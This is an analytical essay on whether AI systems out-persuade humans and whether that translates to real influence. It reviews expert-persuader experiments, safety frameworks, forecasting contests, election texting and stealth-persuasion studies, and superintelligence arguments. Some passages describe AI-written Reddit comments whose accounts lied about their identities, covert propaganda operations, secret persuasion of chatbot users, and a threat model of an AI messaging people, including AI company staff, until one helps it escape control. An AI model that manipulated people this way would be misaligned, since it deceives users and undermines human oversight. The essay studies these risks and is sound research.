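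Nobody has tested this explanation properly. If it is right, persuasion is partly separable from general capability, and more so at the top.

Altman's forecast seems to have been right about the order, since AI systems beat expert human persuaders in text conversations before they could outperform people at nearly everything. It is less clear that persuasion came early. By the time of those contests, AI was already better than most people at programming and many kinds of mathematics, so persuasion may have been one of several abilities that became superhuman at about the same time.

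### How AI companies treat persuasion

AI companies have to answer this question when they decide which abilities to test before releasing a model. They could use general benchmarks to detect a rise in persuasive ability if it always rose with general capability, but they need a separate test if it can rise on its own.

OpenAI originally rated persuasion separately from other capabilities. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI handles severe risks, tracked four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Each had a scale from "low" to "critical", and OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as "medium".

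In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* cut the tracked categories to three and left persuasion out. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

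In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion wasn't even on the new list of research categories, which covers possible dangers OpenAI is still studying. He thought including it had been one of the best things about the original framework. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

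OpenAI could believe that persuasion is distinct from general capability and still think that rules about use are the best way to control it, so its decision doesn't imply that the two are inseparable. But those rules apply only to people who use OpenAI's products, and they don't measure how persuasive the next model is.

Another change in 2025 may matter as much. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had additional specialised training. If persuasive ability comes largely from post-training, those are the most important models to test for it.

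Altman still seemed concerned about persuasion six months later. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he worried more about AI persuading people accidentally than about an intentional takeover. A test of how well a model persuades on request would not directly measure that risk, because the model would be influencing people without being asked.

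By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 as a critical capability level, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still includes it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and doing so could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

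That definition requires effects on behaviour as well as beliefs, so a 10-point shift in a survey would not be enough. Google also labels the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a model that reaches the threshold, partly because it expects manipulation to do harm more slowly than some other threats, giving society time to respond.

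OpenAI had not restored persuasion to its framework by September 2026. In August it slowed the training of its most advanced models because of fears about their hacking abilities, and promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further. The announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security but doesn't mention persuasion. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a new model's hacking abilities as critical under the framework, and still linked to the April 2025 version.

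Google's approach fits the evidence better, but it might miss an increase in persuasive ability. To decide whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment, Google considers factors such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may also run shorter tests for particular dangers. If Google made a change like OpenAI's March 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model's size would stay the same and its benchmark scores might not rise much. Google might then notice that the model was more persuasive only if it chose to run the test for manipulation.

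## Do AI systems persuade better than expert humans, and why?

A test for manipulation needs a baseline for the model, and a skilled human is the obvious choice. Early comparisons found AI and human persuaders about equally effective, according to a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, thought such studies might underestimate how persuasive people are. The human persuaders had often earned nothing for succeeding, or as little as 50 cents, and most studies had used single messages instead of conversations.

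In February 2025 they dealt with both problems in an experiment with 1,242 Americans. Some participants took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader had to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won £10 bonuses.

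Quiz takers chose their persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. Claude's lead was about 10 points when it argued for a wrong answer and 3.5 points when it argued for the right one. The lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point per question.

The human persuaders were ordinary people, so experts might still have beaten Claude. Claude may have won partly because it wrote 5.7 times as much as the humans did. The chat logs show that it sent 9,027 messages averaging 29 words, while the humans sent 3,538 averaging 13 words to about the same number of quiz takers.

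### Four contests with experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans* used much stronger opponents. Its lead author, Kobi Hackenburg, also led the large 2025 study of AI persuasion. Between October 2025 and May 2026, his team ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data.

In the first three experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Software randomly matched each person with a human or an AI, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to provide a lot of information.

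| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of the public recruited online | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Competitors at world championship level | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The debaters' figure pools several experiments. In the first experiment alone, they were 6.0 points behind.

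The experts had good reason to try hard, because they competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. The canvassers received the list of issues a week in advance, and each debater held about five practice conversations with real participants before the first experiment.

AI was especially good at persuading people who initially disagreed with the position. Of these people, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. Within each group, individual persuaders were about equally effective once the researchers allowed for chance, and none outperformed the AI.

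Relying on facts instead of warmth doesn't seem to explain why the humans lost. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening. AI also led by 6.0 points when compared with those conversations alone, and they were no more persuasive than the conversations in which humans relied on information.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised an extra 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated more.

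Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. This may partly be a halo effect, since people who have just been generous may think better of whoever asked them. The researchers raise a similar doubt about participants' ratings of persuasive tactics, on which Claude scored higher than the canvassers for all 14 questions.

The contests were only partly fair. Canvassers normally talk to people in person, and a typed chat removes their voice, face and manner. The software disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, which meant the experts could not use prepared passages. They also couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. These rules made the humans slower than they might be elsewhere, and speed was crucial.

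### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap by giving elite debaters a coaching tool. The debaters could use it to practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The researchers also tried to close it by limiting an AI to roughly the debaters' message length and response time.

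| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| Elite debaters (first experiment) | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |

After coaching, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind the AI. Slowing the AI down reduced the gap to 0.0 points (the table's figures differ slightly because of rounding).

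The models often exceeded the word limit, so the researchers adjusted the instructions every day to match the debaters' average message length. If the models had written too much early in the experiment, they got a lower target later. The averages ended up close, but individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

In a conversation of six turns, the median conversation length in these experiments, an unrestricted AI would write nearly 1,800 words and a debater about 320. Typing speed explains some of this difference. At 40 words a minute, a debater who knew exactly what to say would need more than seven minutes to type a message as long as one of the AI's.

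### More claims, true or false

Hackenburg's team thought the extra words made the AI more persuasive by delivering more information. They used an automated system to extract fact-checkable claims from the conversations and search online for evidence about each one. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed AI.

Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were (R² = 0.89). The relationship was about equally strong among humans and among AI systems. In conversations with similar numbers of claims, AI and human persuaders were almost equally persuasive.

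Persuasiveness seems to depend on the number of claims per conversation, not the number per word. The slowed AI made about one claim for every 28 words, assuming six turns, while the unrestricted AI made about one for every 48.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims did. Participants also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

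The R² of 0.89 is less conclusive than it sounds because it comes from only 13 group averages. Averaging hides most of the differences between individuals, so the number of claims would predict any one person's change of mind much less well. The earlier study of political persuasion found a weaker relationship, and another study found almost no link between citing facts and changing minds.

The evidence about speed and length is stronger because the researchers varied both deliberately and assigned people at random. But this changed several things at once, because a long, instant reply contains more claims and may also look more expert and leave the reader less time to think of objections. When the AI slowed down, people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about 7. This fits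 the theory about claims, although weaker persuasion might itself have lowered people's opinion of the arguments.

Even if making more claims does cause more persuasion, the reason is unclear. Each claim might add a little. A persuader who makes many claims might be more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining any of them. The data don't show which explanation is right. If the number of arguments is what impresses people, a persuader needs to know much less about the listener.

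### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers asked participants about the same issues again. This was ten months after the conversation for most participants and about five months after it for those in the canvasser experiment. The table covers the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who replied.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
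| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 |

AI's remaining effect was small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3 points), and the human effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave.

The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't. Still, the result eases the worry that participants were just giving the answers the researchers seemed to want. Someone who did that in the original session would have little reason to lean the same way ten months later. But this argument covers only the part of the effect that lasted, so we can't tell how much of the other 11 points was real persuasion that wore off.

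AI's effect on opinions also faded no faster than the human one, keeping at least as large a share, about 14% compared with 5%. This counts against the idea that AI persuades better because its long messages overwhelm people and keep them from thinking, since psychologists have found that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster.

### Speed or intelligence?

When AI wrote at the same speed and length as a coached expert, it was no more persuasive. A sceptic could therefore argue that the experiments have little to do with superior intelligence, because AI's advantage comes from its huge store of facts and its writing speed rather than from better technique.

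Arguably, though, producing relevant claims so quickly is itself a general ability. The AI had to understand a stranger's message on any of ten political issues, find relevant facts and turn them into an argument, all in less than a second. A search engine also retrieves facts quickly, but a person still has to choose among the results and write the reply. We normally count quick understanding as a sign of intelligence in people, and many IQ tests are timed.

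The reply is partly right. AI's speed advantage combines at least three things: typing, recalling information and deciding what is relevant. Typing has nothing to do with intelligence, but deciding what is relevant clearly does, since a model that could not do it would just produce long, irrelevant messages. Recall is somewhere in between. It also need not be very accurate, because false claims were as persuasive as true ones, which suggests that fluent and plausible claims may be enough.

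The number of claims predicted differences in persuasiveness among groups of humans as well as between humans and AI. If the sceptic discounts AI's lead over the debaters because it came from making more claims, they may also have to discount the debaters' lead over ordinary people.

Even when slowed down, the AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after they had been specially coached, which is impressive in itself. Davis's mediocre scientist, by contrast, would still be mediocre after a thousandfold speed-up. In this one activity, AI looks like a small-scale version of speed superintelligence, because it is roughly as good as an expert and much faster.

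The slowed AI may even have been at a disadvantage. A debater can spend 92 seconds thinking, but the software chose the AI's delays at random to imitate human timing, and there is no sign that the model used them to reason. A fairer test of quality would let the AI reason for the full 92 seconds before sending its short message. Another test would give debaters unlimited time to write 294-word replies. If they then matched the unrestricted AI, its advantage would come almost entirely from speed.

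A spoken debate would also help test whether throughput explains AI's lead. People speak much faster than they type, and an AI can't usefully speak faster than its listener can follow, so the lead should shrink in speech if throughput is the cause. If AI still won easily, something else must be helping it.

More speed would probably not make AI much more persuasive in text, because the reader has to read everything. At a typical 240 words a minute, reading the 1,800 words that an unrestricted AI writes already takes more than seven minutes, about half the conversation. Adding claims also seems to have diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37, a little over one and a half doublings, came with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If that pattern continued, an AI would need to make about 74 claims to gain another 2.6 points, and few people would read them all.

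A large further gain would therefore have to come from better choices about what to write. These experiments don't show AI persuading in a way that experts could not. A mind that was superhuman in quality might persuade a particular person with a single well-chosen sentence, without needing 294 words or an instant reply. Such an ability could have appeared in the slowed AI, but it did no better than the debaters.

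### A forecast from 2025

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will stay in control of advanced AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest" or at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They were comparing AI particularly with teams of humans, especially teams using simple automated tools. A critical reply from 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, quotes the prediction in full.

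They reasoned that machines easily beat people at games like chess because people are slow, but that many other areas depend so much on chance that good human performance is already close to the best possible.

The critic calls both predictions baseless and says evidence is already refuting them. On persuasion, the critic cites several suicides linked to chatbots and an experiment in which GPT-4 usually beat human debaters when it had personal information about its opponents. The experiment didn't involve persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The suicides are a serious reason for concern, but they don't show whether a trained human would have had more or less influence.

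Hackenburg's results don't refute the prediction either, because it only covers persuading people "against their own self-interest". Changing a survey answer requires no sacrifice. Giving up part of a £1 bonus does, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test with a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often give to charity voluntarily.

The quiz is a closer test because people could win money for correct answers, and Claude persuaded them to give wrong ones more often than humans did. But the quiz takers didn't know they were acting against their interests, the stakes were low, and the human persuaders had no special training. This half of the forecast has not been refuted, mainly because nobody has compared AI with trained humans at persuading people to do something costly or dangerous, which would be hard to test ethically.

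The reasoning behind it has held up less well. AI had nearly twice the immediate effect of skilled humans, so those humans could not have been close to the limit of persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that machines tend to outperform humans where speed matters, but they seem to have underestimated how much speed matters in conversation.

### AI against professional forecasters

The other half of the forecast is easier to test because election results eventually become known. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far. A negative score means the professionals did better, and zero means the teams did equally well.

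| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, the bots were far behind and showed no sign of catching up. By summer 2026 the teams were effectively tied. If they were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would arise by chance about 94% of the time. Four professionals still ranked above every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

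AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. It has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal or whether the United States will attack Iran. In the spring, humans took the top two places and an AI came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot was leading the summer contest by 20 August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. In September, AI systems finished first and second, the first time a machine had won. De Neufville, who now works with a company that makes AI forecasters, had written a year before his report that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

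With only fifty questions, luck plays a large part in who wins. The Cup also ranks individual entrants, while Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking particularly of teams. The contest between teams is a better test of their claim, although its questions cover business as well as geopolitics.

A third comparison, ForecastBench, is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected their predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated statistically since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the comparison still relies on how the superforecasters performed in 2024. The objection is fair, and the institute accepts that its method becomes less reliable every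 month. The objection doesn't apply to Metaculus, where people and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Most of these forecasters are specialised systems from start-ups, but he estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. He is less sure about conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

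Taken literally, the prediction about forecasting has held too, because a tie is not a meaningful win, but it has held only narrowly and not in the way a reader in 2025 would have expected. Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that the bots have caught up with people at a limit that neither can pass. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article from The Economist, calls the existence of such a limit the key question. We can't tell from the latest scores, because two equally good teams would tie whether they had both reached a limit or one was about to overtake the other. If the bots are still level with the professionals after several more seasons, while AI keeps improving at other things, the case for a limit will be much stronger.

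## Does winning in experiments bring influence outside them?

With persuasion, we can check whether an ability brings power, because researchers have measured the ability in experiments and we can look for its effects in elections and on social media. So far those effects are hard to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI systems beat expert persuaders in experiments but sees no sign that they are changing minds on a large scale elsewhere.

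### Texts that few voters answer

Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of it and lost heavily. A few campaigns also had chatbots text with voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. One campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10–20% of those who replied, or roughly two or three of every thousand targeted, kept talking for an hour or more.

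Tadepalli's source for these figures is CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published four days before the election. Other campaigns have had similar results. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal candidate sent AI texts to more than 1.1 million voters in April, and a little under 1% replied. CMOtech US reports that another campaign's nearly 71,000 texts got a 2% response rate and 115 donations, about one for every 600 texts.

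Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting, gives a higher figure. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, one of its partners says that 5–10% of people respond. But he also says that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000–30,000 conversations, or about 1%. Both figures can be true if the company texted the same people several times, or if many replies went no further.

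These reply rates are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. A Republican strategist told NPR that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over only when the voter answers. Most people who ignored the texts therefore never saw anything written by the AI. They may have been tired of political texts. A woman in Cleveland who gets up to five a day told NPR that they make her "super, super annoyed".

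### Propaganda without an audience

Tadepalli's other main example is covert propaganda. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations, which OpenAI rated on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and none of the five scored above 2. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

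That report is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence about today's models. It also covers only the operations OpenAI caught. In a newer case, the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but this is only his impression.

Counting replies may also miss some influence. The newsletter article *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo* reports that most major chatbots cite sanctioned Russian state media because propagandists spread material across the web that developers then used for training. If so, someone could pick up a false claim from a chatbot without seeing the post it came from.

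### Is getting attention part of the skill?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that an AI campaign would spend $48–75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for a traditional campaign. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which is presumably why the saving is only a quarter to a half even though the chatbot costs almost nothing to run.

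Another explanation is that AI isn't yet very good at persuasion in a broader sense. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, counts attracting attention, building relationships, deceiving people and even inventing ideologies as persuasion. By this definition, Linch places AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Experiments suggest a higher position, but Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had in practice, and is moderately uncertain.

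Simon and Linch draw on much the same evidence and differ mainly over what to count as ability. A canvasser who can stop a stranger from closing the door has a real skill, and few experiments test it. But getting a stranger's attention also requires a way to contact them, which depends on resources such as a list of phone numbers or a popular app. Counting all of AI's failure to find an audience as a lack of skill therefore confuses ability with power.

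Researchers could separate the two by giving AI systems and professional canvassers the same phone numbers and letting each write their own opening messages. If the AI got fewer replies, we could attribute the gap to a lack of skill. The midterm campaigns did not make this comparison.

### A secret experiment on Reddit

The best evidence that AI can persuade people outside a paid study comes from an experiment that its subjects didn't know about. Researchers in Zurich used anonymous accounts to post comments written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people share an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch reports that the accounts did better at changing minds than about 98% of real users. The researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash.

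OpenAI had earlier put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile by asking contractors to rate arguments similar to those on the forum. Linch takes the difference as a sign that laboratory tests underestimate how persuasive AI is. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since only the Reddit one is based on changed minds. The Zurich accounts also lied about who they were, which most experiments would not allow. One pretended to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

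Linch argues that the AI's lying makes the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI for serious harm would lie too. That is right, and it also suggests that the AI could gain some of the trust people give to personal experience. The result still fits Simon's view about attention, because people on this forum have asked strangers to change their minds, so the accounts did not have to find an audience.

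### Changing minds and getting signatures

AI has also changed minds during real election campaigns. Simon describes an experiment in the United States, Canada and Poland in which talking to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates changed participants' preferences more than traditional video ads do. Futurism's *Based Voters* reports that about one participant in 25 was swayed. According to the summary of a 2026 episode of the podcast Scaling Laws with David Rand, one of the researchers, voters who favoured the other candidate moved by 3–10 percentage points. However, the participants had already agreed to talk to the AI.

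Persuasion might not matter much if people changed their answers and then did nothing. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Signing took some effort because people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

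A seven-minute conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and by 19.7 points in the second, which mostly used instructions designed to get people to act. The AI also raised donations to the organisations, although by less.

The AI systems and instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, with an increase of 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, with an increase of 23.7 points, let the AI choose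 among all the techniques.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing people's minds and getting them to act are different processes. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures increased mainly among those who did. Supporters may already know the facts and just need someone to ask them to sign.

With so few conditions, the correlations are very uncertain. If we treat each condition as a single observation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. So we can't conclude that the two effects are unrelated, nor can we assume that the AI that does best in an opinion survey will do best at getting people to vote or give money.

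This is a reason to be cautious about most research on AI persuasion, which measures attitudes. But it doesn't explain why AI has had so little visible influence, because even the least effective strategy got many more people to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably getting people to engage at all.

### Multiplying effect by reach

A persuader's total effect on a population is the effect on each person it reaches multiplied by the share of people it reaches. Ben Tappin, who worked on several of these experiments, argues in his essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have concentrated too much on the effect per person.

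Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7% reply to its chatbot, and the chatbot wins over 4% of those who reply, as in the experiment with voters. The campaign gains 680 votes (1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.04). A rival shows the same million voters a much weaker message that wins over only one person in 500, and gains 2,000 votes.

| Method | Share reached | Share of those won over | Votes gained per million |
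|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation by text | 1.7% | 4% | 680 |
| Weak message that everyone sees | 100% | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| AI twice as persuasive | 1.7% | 8% | 1,360 |
| Perfect persuader by text | 1.7% | 100% | 17,000 |
| Chatbot that voters ask about the election | 15% | 4% | 6,000 |

In this example, the conversation is 20 times as persuasive as the weak message but gains about a third as many votes. For the conversation to gain as many votes as the message, 5% of voters would need to reply. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would not be enough.

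A persuader that won over everyone who answered would still gain only 17,000 votes from a million people, and no experiment has come close to that success rate. A more intelligent system could gain more votes only if it also got more people to answer.

These figures are illustrative. People who reply to a political text may be keener than average, or may only want to complain, so 4% could be too high or too low. In the experiments with expert persuaders, most of the effect faded within months. But 680 votes can matter, as in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

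### What an election can reveal

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, because they bought most of the AI ads. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence about AI. Polls can miss by several points for reasons such as misjudging who will vote. In the example above, AI texting changes the votes of 0.07% of people, which is too small an effect to detect beside a four-point error. If the ads had worked early in the campaign, the polls would have picked up the effect and there would have been no late swing. Most of the money also went on ads instead of conversations, so the comparison with the polls doesn't test the kind of persuasion that did well in experiments.

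The same overall result can come from a weak message that many people see or a strong one that few see. In *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, the rhetoric persuaded about 0.94% of the people who would not otherwise have donated if everyone in an average county was exposed to it, and about 9.45% if only a tenth were. We therefore can't judge how persuasive AI is from a disappointing election result unless we know how many people the AI reached.

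Campaigns may also have used AI badly. In AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 57% of the American political consultants surveyed used AI every day, but most still used it for internal tasks such as drafting proposals. The polling site FiftyPlusOne warns that AI-generated ads might backfire, because only 16% of registered voters think AI is mostly good. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive in experiments, but a label could still stop people from replying.

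Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (October 2025) predicted that one side, probably the Republicans, would use AI much more than the other, which could give it a systematic advantage. The Republicans did buy far more AI ads, but other factors outweighed any advantage this gave them. *AI and the Future of American Politics*, also from Schneier on Security, cautions that it may be 2027 or later before we learn which uses of AI mattered most.

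Tadepalli is right that nobody has shown a large effect, and anyone who expected AI to transform these elections should now expect less of the current methods. But his evidence mainly shows that campaigns struggled to start conversations. It leaves open what would happen if a persuasive AI already had people's attention.

### Chatbots that people already use

A company that runs a popular chatbot can reach voters without sending them unwanted texts. About half of American adults used AI chatbots by June 2026, and about a quarter used them daily, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* estimates that 15% of voters would actively seek information about the midterms from chatbots. In the table, a chatbot with that reach gains almost nine times as many votes as the texting campaign with the same persuasive skill.

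People may also come to trust a system they talk to every day. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gave the example of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, and argued that relationships with such chatbots could let an AI persuade people in both subtle and open ways. In the contests with experts, by contrast, the AI and its listeners were strangers.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested whether an AI could secretly influence users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a chat platform run by the researchers. The AI had to bring the subject up naturally, which proved difficult. After five weeks, only a third of the participants it was supposed to persuade had discussed basic income with it. The researchers then changed the platform to create more openings, but 40% of these participants had still not discussed the subject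 by the end. Overall, the AI had little effect on people's political views.

This is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that controlling a chatbot brings easy political influence. Even a platform's owner has to wait for a suitable moment to persuade users secretly, and few people discuss politics while asking for help with practical tasks such as spreadsheets. Basic income was probably one of the easier subjects to bring up, because users mentioned jobs and the economy more often than abortion, immigration or the war in Iran.

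Still, eight weeks is short compared with a relationship that lasts for years, and the experiment covered only one issue. A platform could also influence people without raising a subject itself, by slanting its answers when they ask which candidate to support. Small effects that build up slowly would be hard to find. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that detecting the combined effect of several doses of partisan media would require an experiment with an unrealistic number of participants.

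### When one listener is enough

A machine that needs a person to open a bank account has to persuade only one, whereas an election campaign has to persuade thousands. If the machine messages 1,000 people, 1.7% reply, and each of those 17 people has an independent 4% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%. With 5,000 messages, it is about 97%. Fraudsters rely on the same arithmetic when they send millions of emails that almost everyone deletes.

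The chance that any one person agrees to a dangerous or illegal favour should be far below 4%, and someone might report the messages before the system found a helper. But low reach does much more to protect an electorate than to stop a system that can keep trying until one person agrees. It offers even less protection when the system is messaging people who work with it every day, such as the staff of an AI company, because they read its messages as part of their job.

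## Which notion of intelligence does the argument for catastrophic risk need?

A system that can keep trying until one person helps it may not have to outperform humans at everything to be dangerous. But the best-known argument for catastrophic risk is about superintelligence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may come to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin and escape human control.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
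3. So a system with bad goals could overpower us.

### Two meanings of one word

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept both premises but think "intelligence" changes meaning between them. If so, the argument fails in the same way as "feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark".

On their reading, the claim about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have but at a higher level. The claim about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. AlphaGo already has superhuman instrumental intelligence, but it threatens nobody because it evaluates only moves on the board.

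Müller and Cannon imagine a much better Go program that realises it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They consider this ability to look beyond the game at its wider situation a mark of general intelligence. An adult does the same when she lets a child win at chess so that they both enjoy the game. They see no reason why a program that can think of bribery couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. It might then give up its goal, in which case we can't assume that its level of intelligence is compatible with every goal.

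### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goals, but asks what standard it would use to judge them.

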